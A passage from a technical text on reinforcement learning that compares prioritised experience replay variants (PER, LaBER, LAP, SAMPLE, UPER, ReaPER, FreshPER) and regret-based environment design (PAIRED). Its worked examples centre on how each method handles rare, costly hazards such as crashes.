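At the minimum, moving a little probability from one transition to another cannot reduce this sum, given that the probabilities must add up to 1. That requires g_i² / P(i)² to be the same for all transitions, so the best P(i) is proportional to g_i. Every weighted gradient then has the same size, because the weights cancel the differences in g_i.

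If each gradient in the example buffer is as large as its TD error, the average squared size is 0.119 under uniform replay, 0.045 under fully corrected PER with α = 0.6, and 0.036 at the optimum, which here is α = 1. A batch drawn by PER with the usual α is therefore at least as accurate as a uniform batch 2.6 times its size. Noisy transitions account for 84% of the uniform figure and crashes for only about 8%, so most of the gain in this buffer comes from averaging the noise more efficiently.

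PER comes close to the optimum only if the TD error is a good guide to the size of the gradient. Lahire and colleagues show that, for the squared error, the gradient's size is the TD error multiplied by the sensitivity of the network's output to its parameters. In their example with two transitions, one has a TD error of 1 and a gradient of size 10, and the other has a TD error of 4 and a gradient of size 5. The average squared size is 62.5 under uniform sampling and 56.25 at the optimum, but 132.8 when sampling follows the TD error. They think cases this extreme are rare in practice, and in simplified Atari games they found that sampling by fresh TD errors came close to the optimum.

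They consider out-of-date priorities a bigger problem. Their method, LaBER, draws a large batch uniformly, computes fresh errors for it, and picks the training batch from it according to those errors. With a large batch four times the usual size, LaBER consistently outperformed PER on the simplified games. They also tested three ways of scaling the weights, and dividing by the largest weight in the batch, as PER does, gave the worst results. With that scaling, the agent failed to learn *Seaquest* at all.

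LaBER is less suited to rare hazards because its first draw is uniform. A large batch of 128 from the example buffer contains a crash about once in 78 batches, so LaBER can't train on a crash more often than that, while PER trains on one once in 26 batches. Using LaBER for its fresh priorities therefore means training on each rare transition less often.

Out-of-date priorities don't bias a fully corrected update, because the weight uses the probability with which PER actually drew the transition. But transitions have equal influence only on average over a very large number of draws. A crash that the critic once predicted perfectly has a weight of 1,300, yet the buffer will almost certainly discard it before PER draws it again and applies that weight. Owen's warning about proposals that make an important outcome too rare applies here.

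The weights also can't fix the training of a separate actor, which still learns from transitions where the critic's estimates are poor. A weight can shrink such an update but can't correct its direction. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) instead train the critic on transitions with large errors and the actor on transitions with small ones, and train both on a shared, uniformly drawn part of each batch.

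### Buffer frequencies and deployment frequencies

The 1/N in the formula is a transition's share of the buffer, so full correction recovers the average over the stored transitions. Unlike rare-event sampling, PER doesn't use any event's true probability, so it can't correct for a buffer in which events are more or less frequent than they are in the world.

The buffer can contain too few or too many losses by chance. If the agent has stored 1,000 uses of the action that loses 100 once in 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that none was a loss, in which case the fully corrected estimate of the action's value is 1. If two were losses, the estimate is 0.798.

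Conditions can also differ between training and deployment. Suppose the loss happens 1 time in 1,000 on the training roads but 1 time in 100 on the winter roads where the agent will drive. The action is worth −0.01 on the winter roads, but the fully corrected critic's estimate is still 0.899, so the agent takes the risk instead of the certain 0.5.

To correct for deployment, the designer would have to replace 1/N with each transition's share in deployment. Staging extra crashes also makes this necessary. If staging raises losses from one in 1,000 stored outcomes to one in 100, full correction leaves them at the new frequency, and the estimate falls from 0.899 to −0.01. Recovering 0.899 requires a further weight of 0.1 on each loss and about 1.01 on each good outcome. Changing the mix of training levels creates a similar problem.

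The buffer also reflects how the agent used to behave. Schaul and colleagues found that a uniformly drawn transition typically came from the policy as it was hundreds of thousands of updates earlier. An agent that has learned to drive slowly may still have a buffer full of high-speed crashes, and at β = 1 those crashes still count in proportion to their share of the buffer. Schaul and colleagues suggest multiplying the priority by a ratio that reflects how likely the transition would be under the current policy. This could correct for changes in the agent's driving, but not for changes in its environment, such as the weather.

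### Sampling as a change of loss

Prioritised sampling can also be seen as a change in the critic's *loss*, the function of the error that training tries to make small, usually the squared error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that any combination of a sampling rule and a loss has the same average gradient as uniform sampling with some other loss. Drawing a transition twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its gradient, so the sampling probability can become part of the loss. For example, the gradient of the squared error grows in proportion to the error, while the gradient of the absolute error always has size 1. Sampling in proportion to the size of the error and minimising the absolute error therefore gives the same average direction as sampling uniformly and minimising the squared error.

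For PER with the squared error, the equivalent loss is the error to the power 2 + α(1 − β). With α = 0.6, the power is 2.6 at β = 0, 2.36 at β = 0.4 and 2 at β = 1. The gradient's exponent is one lower, and this is the k in the example above. Only a power of 2 makes the estimate settle at the average outcome. Higher powers pull it toward outliers, and a power of 1 gives the median, which for the risky action is 1 however large the penalty.

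Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, use the case of α = 1 without weights, where the power is 3, to explain why prioritisation speeds up early learning. The gradient of the cubed error is the square of the error, which is larger than the error only when the error is above 1. In their example, 1,000 samples each start with an error of 2. At the same learning rate, the cubic loss reduces the average error to 0.57 sooner than the squared loss does, but its advantage fades as the errors shrink further. This supports leaving the correction incomplete at first, but only as a way to learn faster.

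The speed-up depends on having up-to-date priorities and enough different samples. Pan and colleagues trained a small network to fit a noisy curve that oscillates quickly on one side and slowly on the other. Prioritised sampling worked well when they refreshed every priority after each update, but could do much worse when they refreshed only those in the batch, as PER does. With only 400 training examples, even fully refreshed priorities had a much smaller advantage over uniform sampling. A buffer with ten crashes covers the dangerous region far more sparsely than those 400 examples covered the curve.

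Fujimoto and colleagues used the equivalence to design a replacement for PER, *loss-adjusted prioritised replay* (LAP). LAP has no importance weights, uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and gives the same priority to every transition with an error below 1. They also derived PAL, a loss for uniform replay that has the same average gradient as LAP.

On a simulated humanoid, a standard agent averaged a return of 6,438 with uniform replay, 5,629 with PER, 7,856 with LAP and 8,266 with PAL. There was no meaningful difference between LAP and PAL on any of the five robot tasks, so the gains there came from the loss and not from the sampling. The sampling did matter on Atari, where LAP beat PER in nine of ten games and PAL did worse than PER in six.

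These scores provide little information about rare losses, for which LAP's design is risky. The table shows where each method's estimate for the risky action would settle with α = 0.6, for the original penalty of 100 and for a penalty of 1,000.

| Method | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.899 | −0.001 |
| PER, squared error, β = 0 | −0.33 | −12.2 |
| PER, squared error, β = 0.4 | 0.37 | −5.2 |
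| PER, squared error, β = 1 | 0.899 | −0.001 |
| PER, Huber loss, β = 0 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| PER, Huber loss, β = 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| LAP | 0.98 | 0.94 |

With a penalty of 1,000, the action's expected value is slightly negative, but an agent trained with LAP or the Huber loss would prefer it to a guaranteed 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that moving from the average toward the median can be reasonable, because the critic's targets are unreliable and an outlier may be a mistake. When the outlier is a real disaster, however, this leads the critic to underestimate the danger. With the Huber loss, raising β to 1 makes the estimate less accurate, because the extra replays partly compensated for the loss's limit on the influence of large errors. Full correction gives the right average only with the squared error, so a designer has to choose the loss and the weights together.

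### Outcomes that differ only by chance

PER replays states and actions more often when the critic makes large errors on them, as intended. When an action has a random outcome, PER also favours the stored outcomes with the largest errors, which distorts their frequencies. In September 2026, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof named this second effect *within-group self-selection*. They call transitions with the same state and action *siblings*. In the example with the rare loss, the good outcomes and the losses are all siblings, and at β = 0 PER raises the losses' share of the group's replays from 0.1% to 1.3%.

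Their main remedy, SAMPLE, separates the two effects. It draws a transition by priority, as PER does, then replaces it with a randomly chosen sibling and trains on that one. The agent still trains often on the surprising action, but sees its outcomes in the proportions stored in the buffer. The importance weight depends on the group's average priority, so it is the same for all siblings. With the squared error, the estimate for the risky action would settle at 0.899 for any β.

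In the test with the rare prize, SAMPLE's average return stayed at about 1.97 at every β, while PER's ranged from 1.00 to 1.98. Full correction closed nearly all of the gap in this test and in a second one, where a rare prize lay at the end of a short path. On the frozen lake, where falling into a hole carries a penalty of 300, the results varied too much at most settings to show which method was better. PER did much better on the lake with α at 0.1 than at 0.6, at every β tested. A user who can't identify siblings can therefore avoid much of the bias by prioritising less or correcting fully.

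Siblings are easy to find on a small grid but hardly ever occur in camera images, where no two states are exactly alike. For the simplified Atari games, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof trained a separate network to sort similar images into groups. With rare losses of 30 added to the rewards, SAMPLE did much better than PER in four of the five games. In *Freeway*, where PER had almost completely failed, SAMPLE's average return over training was 38.6, but uniform replay did even better. In the other four games, SAMPLE had no clear advantage over uniform replay.

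Approximate groups are especially risky when the rare outcome is a hazard. Suppose the sorting network ignores the faint sheen of ice and puts icy and dry bends in the same group. A crash on ice is then treated as a chance event on an ordinary bend. When PER draws the crash, SAMPLE will nearly always replace it with an uneventful drive on a dry road, and the critic will learn one average value for icy and dry bends. PER alone would keep replaying the crash, which gives the network a chance to learn that the sheen matters. Before using SAMPLE for safety, a designer should check whether the crashes in each group differ from the other outcomes only by chance.

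## Choosing a priority that noise does not mislead

Importance weights can restore a crash's proper influence on the critic, but the priority still determines which transitions the agent replays. In the 100,000-transition buffer, 31% of PER's replays go to a flickering sensor. Schaul and colleagues explain in an appendix that the ideal priority is the amount the agent can still learn from a transition, and that the TD error is only a stand-in for it. The TD error does not account for chance, information hidden from the agent or the limits of the network, so it is misleading for what they call unlearnable transitions.

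"Prioritized Experience Replay" tried a few alternatives, including the change in a transition's error since its last replay. Suppose again that an action brings a penalty of 1 four times in five and that the critic has learned the average, −0.8. A stored lucky escape has an error of 0.8 at every replay, so the change is zero and the agent ignores it. A crash whose error falls from 10 to 9 has a change of 1. But other updates also move the estimate between replays, which makes the measure unsteady. In preliminary experiments it did no better than the plain TD error, perhaps because the test environments had so little randomness.

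Another variant gave positive errors more priority than negative ones of the same size, on the theory that an outcome can be worse than expected in many ways but better in only one. The results were inconclusive. This rule is a poor fit for hazards, because a crash produces a negative error and so would get less priority.

### Where a large TD error comes from

Let V*(s) be the true average return from state s under the current policy. The TD error is then the sum of three parts:

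δ = [V*(s) − V(s)] + [r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)] + γ[V(s′) − V*(s′)]

The first bracket is the gap in the critic's knowledge, the second is luck, and the third is the error in the next-state estimate that the update relies on. PER adds a fourth source, because it samples by an error it may have recorded long ago. The table gives an example of each, all with a recorded priority of 2 and γ = 1.

| Source | Example | Effect of a replay |
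|---|---|---|
| Gap in knowledge | An icy bend is worth −3 and the critic's estimate is −1 | The estimate improves |
| Luck | A sensor adds or subtracts 2 at random, and the estimate is right | The estimate moves away from the truth, and later outcomes move it back |
| Wrong target | A state is worth −8, as estimated, but the critic values the next state at −6 instead of −8 | A correct estimate gets worse |
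| Old record | The error was 2 at the last replay and is now 0.05 | Almost nothing |

Random variation in outcomes can easily hide an error in the agent's estimate. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* that the average squared TD error is the squared gap between the estimate and the average target, plus the variance of the target. If the estimate is off by 0.5 and outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, the average is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, and learning can remove only the 0.25, about 6% of the total.

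### Reducible loss

Many agents keep an older copy of the critic, called the *target network*, and use it to value the next state, so that the targets don't shift with every update. Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, use this copy to judge what the agent can learn. They compute the loss of both networks on a transition, against the same target, and set the priority to

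p = max(L_current − L_older, 0) + ε

The idea comes from supervised learning, where the comparison model trains on separate data. If that model predicts an example well and the main model doesn't, the main model can presumably learn it. If both predict it badly, the example is probably noise.

An older copy of the critic is a weaker guide, because it has rarely learned anything the current critic hasn't. The table applies the formula, with squared errors, to the lucky escape above and to a crash that ends the episode with a penalty of 10.

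| Case | Current estimate | Older estimate | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, not yet learned | 0 | 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Crash, partly learned | −2 | 0 | 64 − 100 = −36 |
| Crash, partly forgotten | −6 | −9 | 16 − 1 = 15 |
| Lucky escape, average learned | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 |

The formula removes the noise as intended, but it also gives the minimum priority to a crash that the critic has not learned or is still learning. New transitions still enter at the highest priority, so a new crash is replayed early, but its priority may then fall to the minimum and rise again only if the critic forgets the crash. Raising the priority of a forgotten crash would be valuable when the hazard is rare, but the agent recomputes a priority only when it replays the transition, and it hardly ever replays a crash at the minimum. In agents that copy the whole critic at intervals, the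 next copy also resets the difference to zero. Sujit and colleagues found that the average difference before clipping tended to be positive, so in their tasks the rule left many transitions with a useful priority.

The noise test used a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 2 in the far corner and, near the centre, a state that gave a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5. PER replayed the random state very often and failed to solve the task in the time allowed. Uniform replay and prioritising by reducible loss both did better.

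On standard benchmarks, the method also had the best average score in six of nine robot-control tasks, compared with uniform replay, PER and LaBER. On a simulated two-legged walker, PER reduced the score from 2,624 to 523, while reducible loss raised it to 3,435. Reducible loss also beat PER in 15 of 24 Atari games and lost in eight, in runs of 2 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. Avoiding PER's worst failures is a gain, but uniform replay avoids many of them too. In the simplified *Space Invaders*, for instance, uniform replay scored 45.4, reducible loss 38.5 and PER 37.4.

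### Separating ignorance from chance

A crash that the agent has seen twice can look like noise, since the same bend sometimes ends in a crash and sometimes doesn't. It differs from noise in that the agent has little data on it. Statisticians call uncertainty from a lack of data *epistemic* and uncertainty from chance *aleatoric*.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues estimate both kinds of uncertainty with a critic that has ten output branches, or *heads*. Each head predicts the distribution of returns as a set of quantiles, such as the level that the return falls below 10% of the time. Each head trains on a random half of the stored transitions, so their predictions differ more where data are scarce. The epistemic uncertainty E is the variance between heads, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric uncertainty A is the variance across the quantiles after averaging over the heads.

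To combine them, they ask how much one more outcome would reveal about an average. If the uncertainty about the average has variance E and single outcomes scatter around it with variance A, the new outcome reduces the uncertainty to EA/(E + A). For normal distributions, the information gained is ½ ln(1 + E/A). The heads might agree and all be wrong, so they add the squared TD error to E. The priority in their method, UPER, is

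p = ½ ln(1 + (δ² + E)/A)

Dividing by A keeps very noisy outcomes from dominating. But δ is the error on one stored outcome, so it still depends partly on luck. Suppose half the drives round a bend end in a crash, worth −10, the rest are worth 0, and the critic has learned the average of −5. The table compares an agent that has driven the bend four times with one that has driven it 4,000 times, with E taken as roughly A divided by the number of drives.

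| Quantity | 4 drives, 2 crashes | 4,000 drives, 2,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the TD error | 5 | 5 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty A | 25 | 25 |
| Epistemic uncertainty E | 6.25 | 0.006 |
| Priority from E and A alone | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| UPER priority | 0.41 | 0.35 |

PER does not distinguish the two cases. The heads' disagreement differs by a factor of about 900 between the cases, but adding the squared error hides most of that difference. Disagreement alone is therefore the better signal for a crash seen twice, when about a quarter of the heads have trained on neither example. This requires at least one stored crash, because before the first one all ten heads may predict that the bend is safe.

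UPER's priority also does not account for severity. Multiplying every penalty by 100 multiplies δ², E and A by 10,000 and leaves the priority unchanged. A designer who wants fatal collisions replayed more than scrapes has to add that preference separately.

Quantiles also often miss regions of low probability and so underestimate the variance, as Carrasco-Davis and colleagues note. Suppose a critic uses 200 evenly spaced quantiles for the earlier action, which returns −100 once in 1,000 times and 1 otherwise. The lowest quantile marks the level that the return falls below 0.25% of the time, but the loss occurs only 0.1% of the time. With full importance correction, all 200 quantiles therefore settle at 1, and the critic values the action at 1 instead of 0.899. It would still value the action at 1 if the penalty were a million. With all the quantiles equal, A is zero, so the loss gets an enormous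 priority, but the corrected replays never change the estimate.

With enough quantiles to represent the loss, A is about 10.2. The priority is then 3.45 for the loss and 0.0005 for a good outcome, a ratio of about 6,900, compared with 1,000 for the plain TD error. UPER therefore needs importance weights at least as much as PER does to keep prioritised sampling from exaggerating the loss.

The tests all concern noise. In one, five actions had the same average reward of 2, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. PER concentrated on the noisiest action, while UPER learned the averages almost as accurately as a rule given the true errors. In a maze with random rewards near the start and a larger, certain one at the end, UPER learned faster than PER over 300 runs. On 57 Atari games, with three runs each, its median score beat those of both PER and a ten-headed critic prioritised by TD error,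 so the extra heads alone don't explain the gain. In a timing test on *Pong*, the ten heads added about 12% to the running time on a graphics processor and 60% on an ordinary processor.

### Unreliable targets

Neither of these methods was designed for the third source of error, a wrong estimate for the next state. Pleiss and colleagues start from the observation that the last transition of an episode has no next state to estimate, so its target is exact. Earlier targets depend on later estimates. They therefore score the reliability of transition t in an episode of n steps as

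R_t = 1 − (|δ_{t+1}| + … + |δ_n|) / (|δ_1| + … + |δ_n|)

and sample in proportion to R_t^ω · |δ_t|^α. They call the method ReaPER.

Suppose the errors in a four-step episode that ends in a crash are 1, 1, 2 and 6. The reliabilities are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so the agent concentrates on the crash. Once the error on the crash falls to 0.5, the reliability of the step before it rises to 0.89, and the agent turns to that step. This order suits hazards because the mistake that causes a crash often comes several steps earlier, and the agent can't value that step correctly until it has learned what follows.

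In practice the effect is milder, because Pleiss and colleagues use small exponents, α = 0.4 and ω = 0.2. They chose these from three combinations tried on a single game. Suppose the ten crashes in the 100,000-transition buffer have a reliability of 1 and everything else averages 0.5. The noisy transitions' share of the draws falls from 31% under PER to 22%, but the crashes' share also falls, from 0.12% to 0.06%. The crashes lose share because the lower α reduces the advantage of their large errors by more than their higher reliability restores.

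ReaPER's reliability score measures how far a transition's target can be trusted, not whether the outcome was luck. A crash decided by a coin toss gets a reliability of 1 because it ends the episode, although its error is pure chance. The score also uses only the errors within one episode, so the final steps of an uneventful drive over ice can score close to 1, although the episode does not show the crash that might have happened. If a hazard strikes mid-episode, as when a tyre bursts and the car swerves for another fifty steps, the large errors that follow lower the burst's reliability score. ReaPER also needs episodes that end, which rules out agents that run continuously.

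To isolate the effect, Pleiss and colleagues simulated episodes of 10 to 100 steps in which some of the critic's initial estimates were wrong. Always replaying the transition with the largest error was optimal when no estimates were wrong, but became much slower as more of them were wrong. Always replaying the transition with the largest reliability-adjusted error matched the best possible order in every case.

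On the balancing task CartPole, the swinging task Acrobot and a simulated lunar landing, ReaPER reached a set score in 33%, 17% and 21% fewer steps than PER. It beat PER in eight of ten Atari games and tied in the other two, with a median improvement in peak score of 23%. When the agent saw only single frames, which hide the direction of movement, the improvement was 35%. These results measure how soon an agent becomes good, but an agent can reach a set score or a high peak while still handling a rare hazard badly.

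### Old priorities and missing experience

In the curve-fitting experiments described earlier, prioritised sampling lost much of its advantage when most priorities were out of date. Pan and colleagues found the same in Mountain Car, a reinforcement learning task where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used a tiny network of two 16-unit layers so that each update would disturb the estimates for many other states. An agent that recomputed every priority in the buffer did significantly better than one with ordinary PER.

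Schaul and colleagues suggested adding a bonus that grows with the time since a transition's last replay, which takes less computation than recomputing every transition's priority. This would suit rare hazards well, because the agent would eventually replay even a crash that the critic once predicted perfectly, and the replay would show whether the estimate had drifted since.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite approach and lowers the priority of old experience. Its method, FreshPER, stores whole *trajectories*, such as a complete series of searches and answers by a language model, and sets

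p = p_base · exp(−age/τ)

where age counts training steps and τ is usually 500. The justification comes from importance sampling. To learn from a trajectory that an older policy produced, the agent weights it by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it. As the policies diverge, a few trajectories get huge weights and the rest almost none, so the buffer is worth fewer and fewer fresh samples. That number falls at least exponentially with the divergence between the policies, and FreshPER assumes that the divergence grows steadily with training.

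On a question-answering task with a search engine, the model's peak success rate was 74% with FreshPER, 51% with no replay and 34% with prioritised replay without the decay. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the peak scores were 2.30, 0.49 and −0.91, respectively. The decay has to match the task. With τ = 1,000 the Sokoban score fell to 1.50, and with τ = 1,500 the method failed completely.

These experiments don't directly test outdated TD errors. Their base priority was the size of the reward, which never changes after collection, so only the experience itself went out of date. Reward size has an advantage for hazards because a severe penalty keeps its priority even when the critic predicts it. But an equally large positive reward gets the same priority, and reward size doesn't distinguish penalties caused by bad luck from those caused by bad driving.

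The decay soon cancels that advantage. A trajectory with a penalty of 100 starts with a hundred times the priority of one with a reward of 1, but after 2,300 steps it has no more priority than a new trajectory with a reward of 1. Raising the penalty to 10,000 only doubles the time to 4,600 steps. When the buffer is full, FreshPER also discards the trajectory with the lowest current priority, so a trajectory containing a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 steps will probably be gone long before the hazard recurs. Forgetting old trajectories makes sense for a language model whose policy changes quickly, but the hazard behind an old crash is still dangerous after the policy changes. A designer could exempt severe failures from the decay, but this would produce the extreme importance weights that the decay was meant to avoid.

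Pan and colleagues also objected that a buffer may cover too little of the environment. Their remedy starts from a known state and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that increases the TD error, with some random noise added, to find states that the agent may never have visited. It then uses a model of the environment to predict what would happen there and adds these imagined transitions to the batch. They report that the resulting states came close to those that up-to-date priorities would select, and they also applied the method to autonomous driving.

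A learned model can generate new crashes instead of replaying recorded ones. It also lets the program average the target over possible outcomes before computing the error, which removes the effect of chance outcomes from the priority. Both benefits depend on what the model has learned. If it was trained on a thousand dry roads and no icy ones, the program can search simulated roads indefinitely without finding a skid.

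Panahi and colleagues' criticism was broader: with neural networks, they found no consistent advantage over uniform replay. ReaPER addresses the problem of misleading targets most directly. On its three control tasks, it needed 25% to 41% fewer steps than uniform replay, while plain PER needed 10% to 20% fewer in the same results. But these are small tasks with a handful of possible actions, and Korniak and colleagues' humanoid results count against prioritisation. For an agent that controls forces or steering angles, uniform replay is therefore still the baseline that a new priority has to beat.

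### Tests with rare and costly events

The papers that propose these four priorities measure success by average or peak performance. The table lists each paper's closest test to a rare hazard, along with the closest tests for PER.

| Work | Closest test | What makes it unlike a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul and colleagues | One rewarding transition in 131,070; digits with 99% of their images removed | The rare case is a prize or a label, with no severe cost |
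| Sujit and colleagues | A random reward in the middle of a grid | The random reward is frequent and mild |
| Carrasco-Davis and colleagues | Actions and maze squares with noisy rewards | The noise is frequent and there is nothing to avoid |
| Pleiss and colleagues | Episodes with wrong initial estimates | There are no rare outcomes |
| *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay* | A frozen lake with holes | Falling in is a common failure, and the measure is the success rate |

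Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's experiments on the frozen lake and the altered Atari games include rare and severe outcomes, but they compare PER, uniform replay and their own method, so they provide no evidence about the four priorities here. Average scores can't provide that evidence either. If a crash reduces the return by 100 and happens once in 10,000 episodes, eliminating it raises the average return by 0.01, far less than the usual variation between training runs. A method could therefore have the highest average score on its benchmark while treating every such crash as noise.

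Until someone runs that comparison, a designer can combine several priorities. Schaul and colleagues point out that different parts of each batch can be drawn by different measures. For example, the agent could draw 4 of every 32 transitions by the disagreement between heads and the other 28 by TD error. A crash seen twice would then keep a good chance of replay even if transitions with a noisy sensor had high TD errors. The importance weights must use the combined probability, which is one eighth of the probability under disagreement plus seven eighths of the probability under TD error. The agent could also draw a share of the batch using priorities based on measured safety.

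## Generating levels that maximise regret

Even well-prioritised replay can only use what the agent has already met. A simulator can produce hazards the agent hasn't met, but it needs a method for choosing which ones to produce. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this task unsupervised environment design (UED). The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze or the grip of each stretch of road, and an algorithm sets them to make levels that suit the agent as it learns.

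Frank and colleagues' rare-event sampling needed the true probability of each event. UED needs only the range of each parameter, so the designer doesn't have to know how often bridges ice over or which combinations are dangerous. But the algorithm can build only hazards that the parameters can express, so it can't make an icy level unless a parameter controls grip.

### Three rules for choosing levels

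The simplest rule is *domain randomisation*, which draws the parameters uniformly at random, regardless of how the agent is doing. The fraction of levels with a given hazard then equals the hazard's share of the parameter space, which may have little to do with its real frequency. If ice is an on-off parameter, half the levels are icy. If a hazard occurs only when six parameters each take one particular value out of ten, it appears in one level in a million on average.

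Even when a hazard appears, an agent can ignore it and still do well on average. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, one level in 1,000 is dangerous, and training stops once the average return is within 0.002 of the best possible. A policy that scores 0 on every dangerous level but is optimal on the rest loses at most 0.001 on average, so training may well stop there.

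A *minimax* adversary instead learns to choose the levels on which the agent's return is lowest. It finds hazards, but it finds impossible levels more easily. The table compares the adversary's reward with the agent's regret on three levels.

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Minimax adversary's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Icy bend | 10 | −40 | 40 | 50 |
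| Collapsing bridge, where every policy falls | −100 | −100 | 100 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return gets its highest reward from the collapsing bridge, however well the agent drives on other levels. Once it has learned to build that level, no other level would increase its reward. The agent then trains only where every action leads to the same return, so it learns nothing. In a maze, the adversary can produce the same result by walling off the goal.

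The *minimax regret* rule chooses the level with the largest regret, which here is the icy bend. The agent's task is to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

min over policies π of max over levels θ of [U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)]

U_θ(π) is the average return of policy π on level θ, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level.

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference between minimax and minimax regret with two policies and two levels. The first policy gets a return of 0 on both levels, and the second gets 100 on one and −1 on the other. Minimax selects the first policy because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret selects the second because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

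The second example has five levels. One policy returns 75 on all of them, while each of five others returns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. Under uniform randomisation, the unreliable policies score best, with an average return of 80. The reliable policy is best under minimax regret because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

Regret therefore rises with the severity of a failure that the agent could have avoided, but it does not depend on how likely the level is to occur. An avoidable fatal collision produces the same regret whether its level would occur once a day or once a century.

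### How PAIRED trains a generator

PAIRED puts the minimax regret rule into practice with three learners. The *generator* builds levels, the *protagonist* is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the *antagonist* is a second agent that shows what is achievable. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments it has 169 free squares, on which it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks.
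2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. The generator and the antagonist update to increase this number, and the protagonist updates to reduce it.

In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal on step M of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that fails to reach it earns 0. Suppose T is 250 and each agent plays four times. The antagonist's best run takes 50 steps and earns 0.82. The protagonist reaches the goal only once, in 100 steps, which earns 0.64 and brings its average over the four runs to 0.16. The estimated regret is 0.82 − 0.16 = 0.66. If the generator walls off the goal, both agents earn 0, so the regret is 0 and the generator earns nothing.

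The bonus for speed also keeps the levels from becoming too hard too soon. If the protagonist always fails, the generator's reward is 0.91 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps, but only 0.28 for one that takes the antagonist 200. The reward is therefore highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist can't solve. As the protagonist learns to solve easy mazes, the generator has to build harder ones.

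Using the antagonist's best return can inflate the estimated regret when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a drive ends at +1 or −100, whatever the driver does. The true regret is 0. If the antagonist and protagonist each drive four times, the antagonist's best return averages about −5.3 and the protagonist's mean return averages −49.5, so the estimated regret is about 44. The generator would be rewarded more for this gamble than for many real hazards. Dennis and colleagues found that taking the best return made the estimate less noisy, but their mazes contained no such gambles. In an environment with random outcomes, a designer should compare average returns instead, over enough runs to reduce the noise.

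### What the equilibrium guarantees

The theory describes a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues also assume that the generator and the antagonist have found their best joint response to the protagonist. The two then behave as one player whose gain equals the protagonist's loss. In such a two-player game, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimises its worst loss, so the protagonist has a minimax regret policy.

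The guarantee is weaker without the assumption of joint play. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so its regret relative to the antagonist can't be positive at equilibrium. If the antagonist did better on some other level, the generator would switch to that level. The protagonist therefore does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. But this gives little assurance of safety if the antagonist drives poorly. If both agents skid off every icy bridge, the gap between them is 0 and the generator gets no reward for building icy bridges.

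Dennis and colleagues also did not prove that training reaches an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) guarantees convergence in a different arrangement, where the adversary sets the probability of each level in a fixed list. The method gives every level a minimum probability, so a hazard on the list never disappears from training. But the guarantee requires technical assumptions about the policy network, and the designer has to put the hazard on the list.

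### Results in mazes and on a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on hand-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. The table shows their success rates on two of the hardest.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's lead over randomisation disappeared when both methods could place the same number of blocks. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that the earlier comparison gave randomised mazes a budget of 25 blocks but let PAIRED place 50. When every method had 25 blocks, the average return over eight test mazes was 0.4 for randomisation, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for minimax, so PAIRED kept its advantage over minimax. Randomisation also beat PAIRED when both had 50 blocks.

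The other original test used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied extra forces to the robot's joints, and over 300 rounds of training its strength rose from a tenth of the robot's own to equal it. At full strength, the minimax adversary made the task impossible and drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible, and its protagonist coped better when the experimenters changed the robot's physical properties.

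### Why learned generators are unstable

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED on a car-racing simulator, where the generator draws a track through up to 12 points. The tracks became simpler during training. The generator had found easy tracks that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist drove badly, and it kept exploiting this difference. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the protagonist still couldn't drive a simple round track after 5 million steps, although the antagonist had learned to on the same tracks.

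Mediratta and colleagues describe a second failure, in which the generator settles on a narrow set of levels. In their mazes, it built fewer and fewer walls. They explain that a generator is hard to train because it may make more than a hundred choices before it receives any reward. The reward for the same level also changes as the two agents learn. A generator that has settled on open mazes, or on dry roads, may never produce the combination of conditions that creates a hazard.

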